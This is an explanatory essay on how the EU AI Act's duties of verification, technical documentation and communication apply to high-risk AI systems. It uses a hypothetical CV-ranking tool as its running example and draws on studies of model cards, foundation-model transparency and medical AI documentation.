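# Verification, documentation and communication as means of making high-risk AI systems transparent

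## Why are high-risk AI systems opaque, and what is transparency for?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) try to make high-risk systems accountable to people who cannot see inside them by imposing three duties. Verification means checking the system, documentation means recording how its makers built it and how well it performs, and communication means telling the people who need to know. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out all three in detail. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026.

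A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a product regulated by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Software that helps to steer a surgical robot is an example. A system can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams.

In a hypothetical case of the second kind, a logistics company buys a CV-ranking system from a software firm, advertises a job for a warehouse planner and receives 400 applications. The system compares each CV with the job description and with records of past hires, scores it and ranks all 400. A recruiter reads the top 20 and may move people up or down. The applicant ranked 230th is rejected. The European Commission classes a tool like this as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to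 the decision. A tool that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database is exempt from the strict rules because it performs a narrow procedural task.

### What stands in the way of seeing how a system works

The applicant ranked 230th may want to know why. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, a public introduction to the law, says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. The page correctly describes one of three obstacles, each of which needs a different remedy.

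Some models are too complex for anyone to read, their makers included. This was less of a problem with the expert systems of early commercial AI, which applied written rules in a chain that a person could follow. Simple statistical models are legible too. Suppose the software firm had fitted this formula to past hiring data:

score = 2 × (years of relevant experience) + 10 × (holds a logistics diploma) − 5 × (career gap of over a year)

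A skilled reader could recompute any applicant's score and would notice that the last term counts against parents who took long leave. A neural network has no similarly readable line. It turns the CV into numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a non-linear function. The network has millions of weights, or billions if it is a large language model, and usually no single weight represents "logistics diploma". The firm can therefore have access to every weight and still not know why this applicant ranked 230th.

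*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) calls a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow from input to output. It distinguishes interpretable models from explainable systems, which deliver something in the form of an explanation along with their output. For a neural network, this is typically a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method infers afterwards and which may distort what the model did. A justification gives a good reason for a decision without showing how the system reached it. For example, "The car stopped because the law protects pedestrians" does not explain how a camera image led to braking.

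Trade secrecy can hide even a readable model. Even if the firm used the three-term formula, it would probably keep the weights, the training records and any unflattering test results secret, so the applicant would learn nothing more. A legal order can require the firm to disclose this material, though it can't make a neural network readable. Legislators are wary of requiring full publication, however. Gyevnar and colleagues report that many proposed amendments to the draft Act would have made exceptions to its documentation and transparency duties to protect intellectual property. One compromise is qualified transparency, in which the firm discloses everything to a trusted body that must keep it confidential.

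How opaque a system is also depends on the reader. Model weights mean little to a layperson even when the model is a simple formula, and a recruiter with 400 CVs to read has little time for a technical file. The Act takes this into account. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, the information supplied with a system should reflect the "needs and foreseeable knowledge" of the organisations that will use it, with illustrative examples where appropriate and in a language they easily understand. The Act also requires companies to promote AI literacy among their staff, though not to train job applicants, but the 2026 amendments weakened this duty. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-policy think tank, companies once had to take measures to ensure a sufficient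 level of literacy among their staff, whereas now they must support its development but need not guarantee any particular level.

Removing one obstacle can leave the others in place. If the firm published all its model's weights, the model would no longer be secret, but the applicant would still not understand how it works. Testing is possible even when a model is too complex to understand, because testers can count how often it ranks women below equally qualified men without reading the model itself.

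### Transparency as a means and as an end

Complex systems can rarely be fully transparent, so it matters what people want transparency for. Gyevnar and Ferguson, both computer scientists, and Schafer, a legal scholar, argue that their two disciplines use the word differently. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for explaining what models do, tend to treat transparency as a formal property of the model that is worth having because the model is complex, while the law treats it as a means to other ends. They call this mismatch the "transparency gap".

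The people involved in the CV-ranking case need different kinds of information, and none of them needs an interpretable model as such, though one would make some of their work easier. A market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises systems on the market, needs test results and the origin of the training data to check whether the software firm complied with the law. The logistics company wants to use the ranking correctly, and a warning that scores are unreliable for translated CVs may help it more than a diagram of the network would. The applicant, who wants to contest the refusal, has to learn that a machine ranked the CV and what counted in the ranking. If the dispute reaches a court, the judge must divide the blame between the software firm and the employer, which requires logs of what the system did and a record of who configured it.

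Accountability also differs from trust because it concerns blame. Gyevnar and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it gives people good reasons to accept its output as correct, and accountable if it lets them allocate blame when the output turns out wrong, so a system can perform poorly and still be fully accountable.

Scholars had already had a similar argument for years about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its Article 22(3) lets people contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and scholars disagreed over whether this provision, together with Articles 13 to 15, also creates a right to an explanation. One group held that the right to contest should come first and that transparency should be judged by how well it helps people contest decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues think that the AI Act largely takes this view. They also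 cite a warning from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that a company might get away with low-quality automated decisions so long as it attached some explanation to each, whether or not anyone could use it to challenge the result.

The paper's complaint against XAI is broader than its evidence, because the paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure what XAI researchers do. It also cites research on "social" explanation in which researchers do consider who an explanation is for. The paper deals mainly with the Commission's draft of April 2021. The final Act gave affected people a right to complain to an authority (Article 85) and a right to an explanation of some decisions (Article 86), which partly answers the paper's concern that people would have no legal means of acting on what they learned. I think the core of the argument, and of the literature it draws on, still holds because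 it provides a practical test of whether the person who receives a piece of information can do anything with it.

Gyevnar and colleagues divide the Act's transparency duties into "user-empowering" ones, such as instructions and human oversight, and "compliance-oriented" ones, such as technical documentation and quality management. Much of the detail was to come from harmonised standards, European technical standards which, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, give those who follow them a presumption of compliance. They predicted that these standards would favour the compliance side, because industry has so much influence in the bodies that write them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records one harmonised standard published for high-risk systems so far, on quality management. That fits the prediction, but it is a single standard, and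 the others are still in development.

### Who owes what to whom

The Act calls the software firm the *provider* because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The logistics company is the *deployer* because it uses the system in its work. The applicant is an *affected person*, someone subject to a decision that the system helps to make and who usually never operates it. These roles depend on what each party does, so an employer that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could become a provider under Article 25.

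The word "user" can be misleading here because it has several meanings. In the 2021 draft it meant what the final Act calls the deployer, so the "user-empowering" transparency of Gyevnar and colleagues mainly empowers the logistics company. Computer scientists often mean the individual at the screen, in this case the recruiter. In everyday speech, people might even call the applicant a user of the recruitment website.

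*Verification* means checking, by test, inspection or proof, that a system meets a stated requirement. *Documentation* means keeping a written record of how the provider built the system and how it performs. The main record is the technical documentation, a file for authorities and assessors with the contents listed in Annex IV. *Communication* means giving people the parts of this information that they can use, for instance through the instructions for use that a provider must give to deployers. Each depends on the others, since a complete file can contain claims that nobody has tested, and a sound test result doesn't help an employer who never hears of it.

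| From | To | What the Act requires | In the CV-ranking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Authority | Technical documentation, and on request whatever else the authority needs to establish compliance (Articles 11 and 21) | The firm hands over its design choices, data sources and test results |
| Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use, with the system's purpose, performance and limits (Article 13) | The firm tells the logistics company when not to rely on the scores |
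| Deployer | Affected person | Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26) and, for some decisions, an explanation on request (Article 86) | The company tells applicants about the ranking and explains its part in a refusal |
| Provider and deployer | Public | An entry in an EU database; among deployers, only public authorities and those acting for them must register (Articles 49 and 71) | The firm registers the system; the company, a private employer, registers nothing |

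The table has no row for information passing from the provider to the affected person. Apart from the public database, the applicant learns about the system under the Act only through the employer. An employer that bought the system can pass on little more about the model than the software firm chose or was required to disclose.

### When the duties apply

Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include CV ranking systems, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The legislators blame the delay on late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities (recital 40). The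 standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, except Article 6(5) on the Commission's classification guidelines. These sections cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the obligations of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. Most of the rest of the Act that was not already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, as did the duty to mark AI-generated content for generators that were on the market before August. The articles that began to apply in August include some on high-risk systems, such as Article 49 on registration,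 Article 73 on reporting serious incidents and Article 86 on explanations. Could an applicant whom the logistics company turned down in December 2026 already invoke Article 86?

Article 86 arguably has no systems to apply to yet, because Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, sits in Section 1 and does not apply yet. However, the legislators chose exactly which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86 among them. Elsewhere in the Omnibus, they refer to high-risk systems as though they already existed. Article 4a lets providers process sensitive personal data to look for bias in such systems, and recital 9 explains that it should apply early so that they can prepare. Recital 18 gives certain notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out conformity assessments, 18 months from 27 July 2026 to assess high-risk systems on the basis of their existing status. That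 period ends before the Annex I classification begins.

Still, these provisions grant permissions and powers for the run-up and do not impose duties towards applicants. Article 111(2) is a stronger argument against early effect. It says that, except for the prohibited practices, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Any CV ranker in use in December 2026 will have been on the market before December 2027, so on this wording neither the software firm nor the logistics company yet has any duties under the articles on high-risk systems. The Omnibus does not expressly settle the matter, and a court could take another view, but for now the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

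Article 111(2) also gives existing systems a grace period. Under recital 39, it depends on when the first unit of a given "type and model" was sold. If the software firm lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling copies after 2 December with no new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change brings in the full set of rules, including conformity assessment. Without such a change, the exemption for sales to private employers has no end date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, which are listed in Annex X.

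## What must the technical documentation contain?

The software firm will have to write a file about its CV ranker before selling it, and keep the file up to date afterwards. Under Article 11 of the AI Act (given as amended in the European Commission's *Article 11*), the file must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this "in a clear and comprehensive form". The article gives neither the logistics company nor the applicant a right to read the file. If another EU law already requires a technical file for the product, as with a medical device, the manufacturer writes a single set of documents for both laws.

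### The nine points of Annex IV

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the documentation's minimum contents in nine points, which the Commission may amend to keep up with technical progress. The documentation must describe the system, recount how the firm built it, report measurements, and make judgements that the firm has to defend. An assessor can compare a description with the product and repeat a measurement, but can only dispute a judgement.

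| Point | Contents | Kind of statement | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, provider, version, hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Description | Whether the product on sale carries the same version number, and whether the sales material promises other uses |
| 2(a)–(c) | Development steps, third-party models, general logic, design choices and the reasons for them, architecture | Description and account of procedure, with some judgements | Whether the code and settings match the description |
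| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Account of procedure | A sample of the records and the instructions to the people who labelled them |
| 2(e) and 3 | Human oversight measures | Description and judgement | Whether the controls exist and work on the recruiter's screen |
| 2(f) and 6 | Changes planned in advance and changes made | Account of procedure | The version history |
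| 2(g) | Test procedures, test data, metrics, logs and reports | Measurement | The figures, by recounting from the logs or running the test again |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Description | Whether an attack succeeds |
| 3 | Capabilities, limits, accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable harms | Measurement and judgement | Whether the accuracy figures agree with the test reports |
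| 4 | Why the chosen metrics suit the system | Judgement | The reasoning only |
| 5 | Risk management system | Account of procedure and judgement | Whether each listed risk has a measure against it |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the firm's own solutions | Description | Whether the standard covers the requirement in question |
| 8 | EU declaration of conformity | Formal declaration | Whether it names this system |
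| 9 | Plan for monitoring the system after sale | Plan | Later, whether the firm followed it |

Points 2(g) and 7 are more demanding than they look. Under point 2(g), the provider must include its test logs and all its test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons", so it may not submit only the favourable ones. Under point 7, a provider can list the harmonised standards it followed, but if it followed none, it must describe in detail how it met each requirement. The only harmonised standard published so far covers quality management, which is a separate duty, so a provider writing its documentation today would have to describe its own solutions for almost every requirement.

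Annex IV leaves much to interpretation. It applies "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and most of its items are short phrases. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) tried to turn those phrases into instructions that a developer could follow. The team, academics in Pisa working with software developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, broke the annex and Articles 9 to 15 into 94 checklist items and then into 488 questions. A single requirement produced between one and 22 questions. They reflect the team's own reading of the law, and the team has not yet tested the toolkit in a user study, but the number of questions gives a fair idea of how much a provider has to decide for itself.

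### A file for the CV ranker

The entry on purpose might read: "Version 3.2 ranks applications for warehouse and logistics jobs, for a recruiter to review." If a logistics company then uses the software to rank accountants, anyone with the file can see that the software's developer never described it as fit for that purpose.

Under point 2(b), the firm must state what the system is designed to optimise for. Suppose the answer is "similarity to applicants whom employers hired in the past". Even though the network itself is unreadable, an assessor who reads this answer will suspect at once that the ranker repeats old preferences. In their toolkit, Punzi and colleagues also ask which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. As evidence, they suggest an ablation test, in which developers remove one attribute from the CVs and score them again. If the average score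 rose by four points out of 100 after the firm deleted career gaps, the assessor would know that gaps count against applicants, even though nobody wrote such a rule.

The firm might report that its data consists of 60,000 applications to 12 employers between 2019 and 2025, each labelled "hired" or "not hired". An assessor could draw a sample and might find that one employer supplied most of the applications. The toolkit's more detailed questions about CVs cover which languages the system supports, how the firm verified any translation, and how it chose the people who labelled the test data.

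The test report is the part that an assessor can check most directly. Suppose the firm kept 2,000 applications out of training, and experienced recruiters judged 800 of them suitable, 400 from women and 400 from men. The ranker places 72 of the suitable women and 48 of the suitable men below the cut-off for human review:

- missed suitable women: 72 / 400 = 18%
- missed suitable men: 48 / 400 = 12%
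- missed suitable applicants overall: 120 / 800 = 15%

The assessor can recalculate all three figures from the logs. A firm that reported only the 15% would hide the difference between the groups, which is why point 3 requires accuracy for specific groups and point 4 requires the firm to justify its metrics. In the risk management entry, the firm should then list the higher miss rate for women, describe the measure it took and explain why it considers the remaining gap acceptable. An assessor can check whether the firm took that measure, but Annex IV sets no threshold for the gap, so whether six percentage points are acceptable is a matter of judgement.

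Now suppose that the applicant ranked 230th is a woman with a career gap whom those recruiters would have judged suitable. A reader of the file knows that the ranker missed 18 in every 100 suitable women in the test, that it favours people who resemble past hires and that career gaps lower scores on average. The file cannot explain why she came 230th, because the firm wrote it before she applied. Her career gap may have lowered her rank by 150 places or not at all, since an average effect over thousands of CVs does not determine the effect on one. Explaining her rank would require her CV, the job description, the exact version of the system and, with a neural network, a post-hoc explanation method.

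### Tracing a result back to a decision

The file does help with a different question about her case, which is who decided what. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll, in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), argues that accountability requires traceability: records that connect what a system did to how people built it and for what purpose. In the applicant's case the chain could run like this:

1. The log shows that she came 230th with a score of 41, and that version 3.2 produced the score.
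2. The entry for version 3.2 shows that the firm trained it on past hiring decisions, and gives the reason.
3. The test report for that version shows the 18% and 12% miss rates and carries the signature of the engineer responsible.
4. The risk management record shows that the firm knew of the gap and released the version anyway.

Although no step in the chain explains the arithmetic inside the network, a court could use the chain to divide the blame between the firm that accepted the gap and an employer that, for instance, raised the cut-off against the firm's advice. But if the log omits the version number, the chain breaks at the first step, and nobody can tell which test report applies.

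According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, a provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. For the same period, it must keep the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and, where a notified body took part, that body's decisions and the changes it approved. Each member state must decide what happens to the documents if the provider goes bankrupt or closes down during that period. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU internal-governance rules keep the technical documentation with the documents that financial services law already requires.

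The ten years run from the sale, not the last use, so a firm that sold a ranker once, in January 2028, would no longer have to keep the file in 2039, even if the ranker were still in use. The article also does not expressly require the firm to keep superseded versions of the file. Point 6 of Annex IV requires it to describe relevant changes over the system's life, but someone disputing a 2028 ranking in 2031 would rather have the 2028 file than a later description of the changes.

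### From datasheets to machine-readable cards

Developers were writing documents like these before any law required them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet stating their characteristics. A datasheet records why someone collected a data set, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *Model Cards*, which document a trained model, including its intended uses and its performance for different groups. Point 2(d) of Annex IV adopts the earlier term and calls for data requirements "in terms of datasheets".

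A provider can reuse these formats, but they will not give it a complete file. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont et al., 2024) reviews studies that compared them. In a study of the six most widely used formats, AI Factsheets covered most of what the draft Act required, and Model Cards and an OECD classification framework came next. Most of the six covered data well. A later comparison of 36 formats found that they lacked information about the system as a whole and its context of use. For example, a model card for the CV ranker's language model would omit the prompt that the software firm wrote, the cut-off score and what the recruiter sees on the screen, any of which could be the reason a good applicant's CV goes unread.

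Use case cards document what a system is for, so that a reader can work out its risk level under the Act, but they leave out the technical details and the risk management. Golpayegani and colleagues designed AI Cards to cover all three. An AI Card gives people a short overview of one use of a system, including its risks, without revealing confidential details. The same information is also recorded as statements in a fixed vocabulary, which software can process. For the CV ranker these might be "version 3.2 *has purpose* ranking applicants" and "version 3.2 *has risk* missing suitable women". A program could then list every risk that has no measure against it, or compare two products for a buyer.

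The machine-readable form also makes it easier to keep the file current, as the Act requires. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the Act is unclear about which changes should trigger an update. A "substantial modification", one that affects compliance or the intended purpose, surely does, but developers make many smaller changes, and it is hard to say which of them count. Documentation that changes along with the code is less likely to become outdated. However, software can detect a missing group error rate but not an incorrect one, such as 18% entered where the correct figure is 25%.

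The proposal also lacks official backing. When Golpayegani and colleagues wrote, the Commission's draft request to the European standards bodies did not include a standard for documenting data, models or systems. The researchers had to base their vocabulary partly on international risk management standards that do not match the Act.

### When the model comes from another company

So far the software firm has trained its own model, but many firms will not. In the case that Punzi and colleagues study, the provider sends CVs and job descriptions to another company's large language model without training it further. Such a model is a *general-purpose AI model*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many systems. If the software firm used one, it would still be the provider of the CV ranker and would have to prepare all of the technical documentation.

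The firm can fill in some of the documentation without help. It knows its own prompt and purpose, and it can run the 2,000 test applications through the model and count the errors. It depends on the supplier for other entries, such as where the training data came from and whether that data included any of the test CVs. If the model is open, the firm could apply explanation methods to its internals and publish the scoring steps. If the model is closed, Punzi and colleagues suggest using the supplier's model card instead.

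#### What the supplier owes under Article 53

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the supplier to give companies that want to build on the model enough information to have a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, this information must at least cover the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type, origin and curation of the data.

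The list includes no test results. A supplier must record its evaluation results in a fuller file, but only authorities are entitled to that file. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that national authorities can ask the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, to request it for them. An authority investigating the CV ranker may therefore be able to read how the language model performed in its supplier's tests, while the firm responsible for the ranker may not. Punzi and colleagues find that the EU's voluntary code of practice for model suppliers leaves this gap largely unchanged. The general duty to enable a "good understanding" could support a demand for more than the list, but the supplier can invoke the trade secrets clause in response.

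Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. Users of an open model can inspect far more of the model itself, though they may be told less about how it was made.

#### What Article 25 adds

Article 25 deals directly with the relationship between the companies. Unlike Article 53, which already applies, it has been postponed. It contains two rules on handing over information, and which one is relevant depends on how the CV ranker was created.

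Suppose first that there is no software firm, and the logistics company becomes a provider itself by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. Article 25(2) then requires the chatbot's original provider to cooperate. Before the 2026 amendment this meant supplying "necessary information" and reasonably expected technical access and assistance, which left plenty to argue about. As the European Commission's *Article 25* now has it, the duty includes, where relevant:

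- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's obligations
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Known failure modes are what an employer can least easily discover alone, and what Annex XII does not mention.

The duty does not apply, however, if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough. An employer that ignores it still becomes a provider and must write the full technical documentation, with no right to the information it needs. By strengthening the duty to cooperate, the amendment may also have given original providers more reason to opt out.

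In the more usual case, the software firm builds its product on a model from the start, and Article 25(4) applies. The firm and its supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, access and assistance that the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies that this duty covers. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, a news report from April 2026, described the change as extending cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers. The European Union also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable under Article 99(4), which allows fines of up to €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if higher. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, which a small software firm could use when negotiating with one of the largest AI companies, but it had not done so when Punzi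 and colleagues wrote their paper.

Article 25(4) has no opt-out for suppliers who forbid high-risk use. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) argues that it needs one. A search engine that an AI agent calls while assessing a job application is arguably a supplier to a high-risk system, yet its operator may never learn of this use. If every such company had to be ready to document its service for high-risk use, rules meant for a few sensitive systems would apply to much of the digital economy, and some suppliers might withdraw from hiring or medicine. Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers exclude such use in their terms. The exclusion would not apply if the supplier had marketed its product for high-risk uses, or had known of the use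 and accepted it.

The paper appeared in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and its main proposals would reduce the burden on suppliers. The search engine is still a good example, because a written agreement is unlikely there. It is a weaker guide to the language model at the centre of the CV ranker, which does most of the ranking. Schnurr's own test supports this distinction, since it lets the provider ask more about an input the more that input shapes the system's risks. An exclusion clause that worked for both would let the most influential supplier opt out as easily as the least influential.

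Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models. The publisher of an open model may therefore need a written agreement with a firm that merely downloaded the weights, even if Article 53 excuses the publisher from writing documentation. Schnurr's requirement of a direct contract would probably resolve this, but the firm would then have only what the publisher chose to put online.

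Schnurr suggests a form of qualified transparency for information too sensitive to give to a customer. The supplier could show it to an authority or a trusted third party, which would check it and give the customer only an assurance. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for either option. The companies could arrange a third-party check by contract. Sending the information to an authority, however, would change to whom the supplier owes its duty and would need at least official guidance.

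### The simplified form

Smaller providers may present the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The Act originally gave this option to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees. The 2026 amendment extended it to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have limits on turnover or assets.

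The argument for the extension is cost. The Commission's proposal, circulated by the Council of the European Union, warned that delays to standards and guidance risked making compliance significantly more expensive. Recital 6 of the amending regulation adds that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms, and that a growing company should not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. Writing a file has a large fixed cost because the firm must answer the same questions about the ranker whether it sells to five employers or 5,000. A firm with 30 staff may have no compliance department to do this.

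However, the danger to applicants depends on what the system does and how many people it ranks, not on the size of the firm that made it. The Act itself classifies systems by their use. A software firm with 40 employees could use the simplified form even if it sold its ranker to 500 employers and the system ranked 400 applications a year for each, or 200,000 in total. A multinational that built a ranker for its own 5,000 applicants would have to write the full file. Small firms are also likely to depend on other companies' models, so the simplified form may often go to the providers who know least about what is inside their product.

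Article 11 lets small firms present the Annex IV elements in a simplified form, but they must still include every element, and the file must still demonstrate compliance. Shorter descriptions of architecture and hardware would save the software firm work with little harm to anyone. But if the form reduced the test reports to a single accuracy figure, the assessor would see the 15% and miss the difference between 18% and 12%.

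## How complete and reliable is the documentation in practice?

An entry in a technical file can be missing, vague, outdated or false. It is missing if the software firm leaves out the ranker's miss rate for women, and vague if the firm writes only that it "tests regularly for bias", which gives an assessor nothing to check. It is outdated if the figures are for version 3.1 when the firm is selling version 3.2, and false if the firm reports a miss rate of 18% when its logs show 25%. Anyone who knows what Annex IV requires can spot a missing or vague entry by reading the file, but an outdated or false one can look fine until someone compares it with another source.

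Researchers have had almost no real Annex IV files to study, because firms do not have to write them yet and will not have to publish them. The evidence so far comes from documents that resemble parts of these files and from people who produce such documents professionally.

### Model cards

The largest count, now four years old, is in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). It covers the 74,970 model repositories uploaded to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a model card. Those models drew 90.5% of all downloads, so most of the models without cards had few users. To find out what the cards contained, the researchers wrote a program that searched them for keywords typical of each standard section.

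| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the top 100 cards, by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers explained how they had trained a model far more often than they explained where it fails. Those who reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set. For the CV ranker, that would mean reporting the overall 15% but not the 18% and 12% that make it up. These shares overstate how much developers documented, since a keyword search would count a section that says "this model may have limitations" the same way as a page of test results.

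About 85% of the environmental sections (542 of 639) appear to have come from automated training tools, which generate part of the card while they build the model. The environmental and training sections were also the only two whose share grew over time. This gives some support to the idea behind AI Cards, at least for quantities that a program can measure, such as energy use, but judging which uses of a model are unsafe is harder to automate.

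Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding missing documentation. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards of roughly 600 words each for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose moderately compared with 92 similar models, although a download does not show that anyone read the card or acted on it. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so the time required does not explain why developers had skipped a basic card. However, an outsider can't supply test results that the developer never recorded.

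A smaller and newer survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), graded 100 Hugging Face cards by how fully they covered each topic. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability. The two studies used different samples and methods, so they don't show that evaluation reporting rose from 15% to over 90%. Both found that technical details are documented more readily than information that might put off users.

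### What developers of general-purpose models disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, including the sources of training data and protection for whistleblowers. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Stricter marking probably explains some of the fall. The team had rewritten the indicators and added companies that it had never scored before. It had also made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's home page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Better evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing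 power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the seven companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than the six whose reports the index team compiled from the information it could find.

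The most awkward gap for a software firm that builds its ranker on one of these models concerns testing. Most developers published evaluations of their models, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed *train-test overlap*, the extent to which test material also appeared in the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers, so a firm that chooses between two models by their published scores may be comparing how much of the test each one memorised. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, but mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

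The EU already requires suppliers of these models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office (Article 53(1)(d)). The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, several of which had released new or updated models since August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026, so the finding reflects what suppliers did before they could be fined.

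The researchers found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar file for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. They assessed all five on up to 242 points, rating each point sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient and weighting it by importance. The four labelled summaries scored between 82.5% and 92.9% for transparency and between 71.1% and 97.1% for usefulness, compared with 33.3% and 24.5% for the Phi-4 file. The Phi-4 file had no section on user data, and Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". That answer would have passed a check of only whether the field contained text.

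High scores also need careful interpretation. Bria AI scored 87% for transparency partly because it reported training only on licensed data, and the template asks for little more in that case. The evaluators did not check the documentation against the training data, so undisclosed web scraping would not have changed Bria's score.

### Medical devices

Makers of medical AI have worked under product-safety law for years, so their documents offer the closest preview of documentation under the AI Act. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 radiology products in Class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category. All carried the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. In January 2023 the team collected what the vendors had made public on their websites, in open-access papers they had co-written, and in EUDAMED, the EU's medical device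 database. One researcher then answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for full information, half a point for partial information and zero for none.

The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Eleven of the 14 vendors fully explained what their products were for. Ten had published performance results, but only five gave any breakdown by demographic group, and seven disclosed nothing about their training data. One vendor discussed the harm a wrong output could do, and judged it negligible. None described how it monitored its product for bias. The maker of Vara, the breast-screening product that scored highest, reported that the data might underrepresent elderly women but did not warn that nobody had yet tested the software outside Germany.

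These figures cover only the documentation that vendors published. Fehr and colleagues state that vendors may have given more to regulators and hospitals. EU law did not require them to publish much. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023) explains that only makers of implantable and Class III devices must provide a public summary of safety, performance and clinical evaluation. The vendor with 6.4% may therefore have given its notified body either very good or very poor documentation. The researchers also spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, and could not tell whether the information they found described the version on sale.

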